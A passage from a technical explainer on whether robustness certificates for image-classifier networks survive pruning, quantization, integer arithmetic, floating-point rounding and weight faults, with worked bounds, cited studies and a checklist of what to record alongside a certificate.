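This holds at every point of the ball, so it also holds for the smallest margin. If a verifier has proved that the original network's margin is above 2τ everywhere in the ball, the compressed network is robust there too.

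*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the rule for transferring a certificate from the pruned network to the original, since the pruned one is easier to verify. The proof bounds the difference between the two networks' margins, so the rule also works from the original to the pruned network. The bound also implies that if an allowed change to the input lowers one network's margin below −2τ, the same change fools the other network.

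The difficult part is finding τ. Comparing the two networks' scores on test images isn't enough, because τ has to hold for every allowed version of each image. For networks whose activation functions never enlarge a change, such as ReLU, Li, Liu and colleagues add up one term per layer:

> τ ≤ the sum over layers of [ largest row sum of the absolute weight changes × largest value entering the layer × the product of the largest row sums of all later compressed layers ]

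If a single layer has 100 inputs between 0 and 1 and we round its weights to levels 0.01 apart, each weight moves by at most 0.005, so each output moves by at most 100 × 0.005 × 1 = 0.5. The margin between the correct class and a rival can therefore fall by up to 1, so the proved margin has to exceed 1. The margin falls by the full 1 if all the inputs are 1, every weight of the correct class rounds down by 0.005 and every weight of the rival rounds up by 0.005.

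This is very unlikely, and a developer who has already rounded the weights doesn't need to assume it, because the actual errors are known. If they are spread evenly between −0.005 and 0.005, their absolute values average 0.0025, which makes τ about 0.25 and the required margin about 0.5.

In a deep network, later layers multiply the error. If six more layers follow and each has a largest row sum of 5, an error of 0.5 in the first layer can grow to about 7,800, and no realistic margin is twice that. The formula is useful mainly for shallow networks and networks trained to keep their norms low. A verifier might find a smaller τ by treating the two copies as one network that outputs the difference between their scores, but bounding that difference is itself a verification problem.

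Heavy pruning makes τ much larger than 8-bit rounding does. If pruning removes 90 of the 100 weights in the example, with an average size of 0.02, an output can move by 1.8, so the proved margin has to exceed 3.6. Retraining then changes the remaining weights, and τ has to include those changes too. For a network that keeps 0.5% of its weights, verifying the final copy is almost certainly the better choice.

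Anyone who plans to transfer certificates should save the proved margin for each image, not just the verdict. A verifier that stops as soon as its bound becomes positive may record a margin of 0.01 when it could have proved a margin of 2. Subtracting 2τ from the margin in the network's last layer avoids this problem, because a positive bound then means that the certificate transfers.

### Reusing smoothing certificates

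Randomised smoothing has a similar rule, with probabilities in place of scores. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, estimate ζ, an upper limit on how often the original and compressed networks give different answers on noisy copies of an image. If the original network returns the top class with probability at least p, the compressed one returns it with probability at least p − ζ. As long as p − ζ is above one half, the new certified radius is

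> R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p − ζ)

For σ = 0.25, p = 0.9 and ζ = 0.01, the radius falls only from 0.32 to 0.31.

The method saves time because small probabilities take fewer samples to estimate. Estimating a probability of 0.05 to within half a percentage point at 99% confidence takes 41,500 noisy copies, whereas a probability of 0.5 takes 216,900. After 8-bit quantization, the average ζ was 0.009 for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 for a ResNet50 on ImageNet. The method runs the compressed network on the same noisy copies as the original and compares its answers with the original's stored answers. When p is already close to 1, reuse has no advantage, so the method certifies the compressed network directly.

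In the best case, for the 8-bit ResNet-110, certifying 500 images took 0.71 hours instead of 2.91 for the same average radius. Reuse helped less with pruning. With 20% of the weights removed, the speed-up ranged from 0.87-fold to 1.63-fold, so in some ImageNet tests reuse was slower than certifying from scratch. ATMC often removes more than 99% of the weights, which would probably make the two networks' predictions differ far too often for reuse to help.

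Unlike τ, ζ comes from running the compressed network, so it can include the effects of rounded activations if the test uses the device's own arithmetic. The result is still a smoothing certificate, with the usual limits. The chances of error also add up, so the 0.1% that Ugare and colleagues allow for the original certificate and the 0.1% they allow for ζ total 0.2%.

### Why integer networks need their own verifiers

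Many small devices also calculate in integers, so they round and clip the result of every neuron. A verifier needs to consider two linear cases for a ReLU, but the output of an 8-bit neuron is a step function with up to 256 levels. According to *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020), these steps make the linear methods that work well for ordinary networks extremely inefficient.

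The results also don't change steadily with the number of bits. Suppose a neuron's exact value is 5/16 and the network answers correctly only if the stored value is above 0.3. Rounding to halves gives 1/2, rounding to quarters gives 1/4, and rounding to eighths, with ties going up, gives 3/8. The answer is right with one fractional bit, wrong with two and right again with three. Giacobbe and colleagues built a small network whose robustness changes in this way and saw the same thing in their digit classifier, where some images were robust at 7 bits but not at 9 or 10. A proof at one precision therefore doesn't cover a higher or a lower one. Attacks don't always transfer either. A fifth of those found on the full-precision classifier failed at 10 bits.

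Giacobbe and colleagues verified integer networks by translating every operation into a logical formula about bits. A general-purpose solver then searched for an allowed input that changed the network's answer. If none existed, the network was robust for that image. For a network with only 106 neurons after its input layer, the median check took 18 minutes at 6 bits, 3 hours 41 minutes at 8 bits and almost 9 hours at 10 bits.

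Henzinger and colleagues showed that much of this time was avoidable. They first calculated an interval for every neuron, as IBP does, and used it to delete activation-function cases that could never occur. They also removed repeated multiplications and gave each number only as many bits as it needed. On a 6-bit digit classifier with about 52,650 parameters, the median time fell more than 500-fold among the checks that finished. With changes of up to four input levels, their method solved 56% of the problems, compared with 1% for the earlier one. Most of the improvement came from the intervals. Without the simplified activation functions, the number of solved problems fell from 318 to 88. Training that keeps intervals narrow should therefore help integer verifiers too.

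Later methods include *QVIP* (2022), which uses integer linear programming, and the graphics-card verifier published with quantization-aware IBP.

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying integer networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. It includes NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. Verifying ordinary ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the PSPACE-hardness result suggests integer networks are harder to verify in principle.

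However, the proof has little bearing on an 8-bit image classifier. It uses neurons that can be exponentially many bits wide, because the width is written in binary, and it allows conditions on individual output bits. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that specifications don't normally need such conditions. With the width fixed at 8 bits, running the network once is enough to check a proposed adversarial example, so deciding whether one exists is in NP, as it is for ordinary networks. Better methods can shorten the slow run times, which come from the staircases and the solvers.

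### When floating-point error breaks a proof

Even without quantization, a verifier and a device may not compute the same thing. Most verifiers analyze the network as if it used exact real numbers, while computers normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, and round after every operation. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where 2²⁴ + 1 doesn't fit and rounds back to 2²⁴. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both.

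Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding errors can invalidate a certificate. They trained networks against PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with a complete verifier. For some images, the verifier reported that no adversarial example existed, but the running network misclassified an image inside the box. The rounding errors differed across the five convolution implementations they tested on CPUs and GPUs, so a network that is safe on one machine can fail on another.

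These failures happened where the true worst-case margin was almost exactly zero. Jia and Rinard searched for such cases deliberately, so their results aren't evidence that most certificates are wrong, but a certificate is supposed to hold even against an attacker who searches for the same cases.

Some verifiers allow for their own rounding errors and correctly bound a network's exact output. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that these bounds can still miss the output of the deployed network. Processors that split a sum into parts may add the parts in a different order each time, so one image can have several possible outputs. Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't solve this unless the device uses that precision too.

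Researchers have also built networks that behave differently depending on the arithmetic used to run them, and all the verifiers they tested gave wrong results for these networks. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network by accident. The risk is greatest when a company certifies a network from somebody it doesn't trust.

The 2τ rule can cover floating-point error if τ includes a proved limit on that error. With the usual rounding, adding n products in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, gives an error of at most about

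> n × 2⁻²⁴ × the sum of the products' absolute values

For 100 products whose absolute values add up to 5, this is 0.00003, far less than the 0.5 from rounding the weights in the earlier example. For the sum with 2²⁴, the large terms raise it to about 6, so a certificate with a normal margin would not carry over. The formula covers only plain sums, and some graphics-card programs rearrange convolutions to run faster, which produces larger errors. Jia and Rinard think existing error analysis could be extended to these programs, but note that nobody had yet studied how well that would work. They also warn against choosing a tolerance by trial and error, since that proves nothing.

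Integer arithmetic avoids the problem because integer sums are exact in any order, as long as the running total fits in the register. Adding 1,000 products of 8-bit numbers takes about 27 bits, so a standard 32-bit register is large enough. Jia and Rinard therefore suggest quantized networks as a remedy, and Szász and colleagues describe fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to get proofs that hold on the device. Quantization slows verification, but it makes clear exactly which calculation the verifier has to check.

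This only helps if the device uses integers throughout. Rehman and Shafique set the software on their Nvidia device to prefer 8-bit arithmetic, and it still ran one of EEGNet's convolutions in 32-bit floating point. The "8-bit" version also took about twice as long to run as the original, partly because of the extra conversions. A proof about a purely integer EEGNet would not have applied to the network on that device.

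### What to record with a certificate

A certificate is only useful to someone who can tell whether it applies to the network in front of them. This takes at least six pieces of information:

| Record | What to include |
|---|---|
| Weights | A digital fingerprint of the final file, after pruning, rounding and fine-tuning |
| Arithmetic | The number format of weights, activations and running totals, and the rounding rule |
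| Hardware and order of operations | The device, the software version and any layers that run in a different format |
| Preprocessing | Every step between the sensor and the network, such as cropping and rescaling |
| ε | Its size, its units and the way of measuring changes |
| Inputs checked | The images and their labels, with the proved margin for each |

Verification has to account for preprocessing, which is easy to forget. If the software divides pixel values by 0.25 before they reach the network, an ε of 8/255 on the image becomes about 0.125 at the network's input. A verifier that uses 8/255 at that point proves robustness to changes only a quarter as large as intended. Resizing or compressing the image would need separate analysis, because these steps mix neighbouring pixels.

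A certificate doesn't cover damage to the weights after release, for example from memory faults. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* simulated faults that left some weights stuck at zero in a small digit classifier trained against PGD. Without faults, the classifier was about 90% to 92% accurate under attack at ε = 0.3, whether it kept all its weights or only a fifth of them. With 40% of the remaining weights stuck at zero, average accuracy under attack was 60% for the full network, 81% for the version that kept 60% of its weights, and 55% for the version that kept 20%. With 80% stuck, every version was close to guessing.

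Adversarial training made the classifier more sensitive to faults than ordinary training did. Pruning had no clear effect, but the evidence is weak because each setting had only five runs and the standard deviation for the full network was about 30 points.

A weight stuck at zero has the same effect as a pruned weight, so a large enough margin can cover a few faults. If no weight in the last layer is larger than 0.2 and no input to that layer is above 1, a single fault there moves one score by at most 0.2, so any proved margin above 0.2 covers it. For greater damage, the device can compare its stored weights with the recorded fingerprint and stop relying on the certificate if they no longer match.
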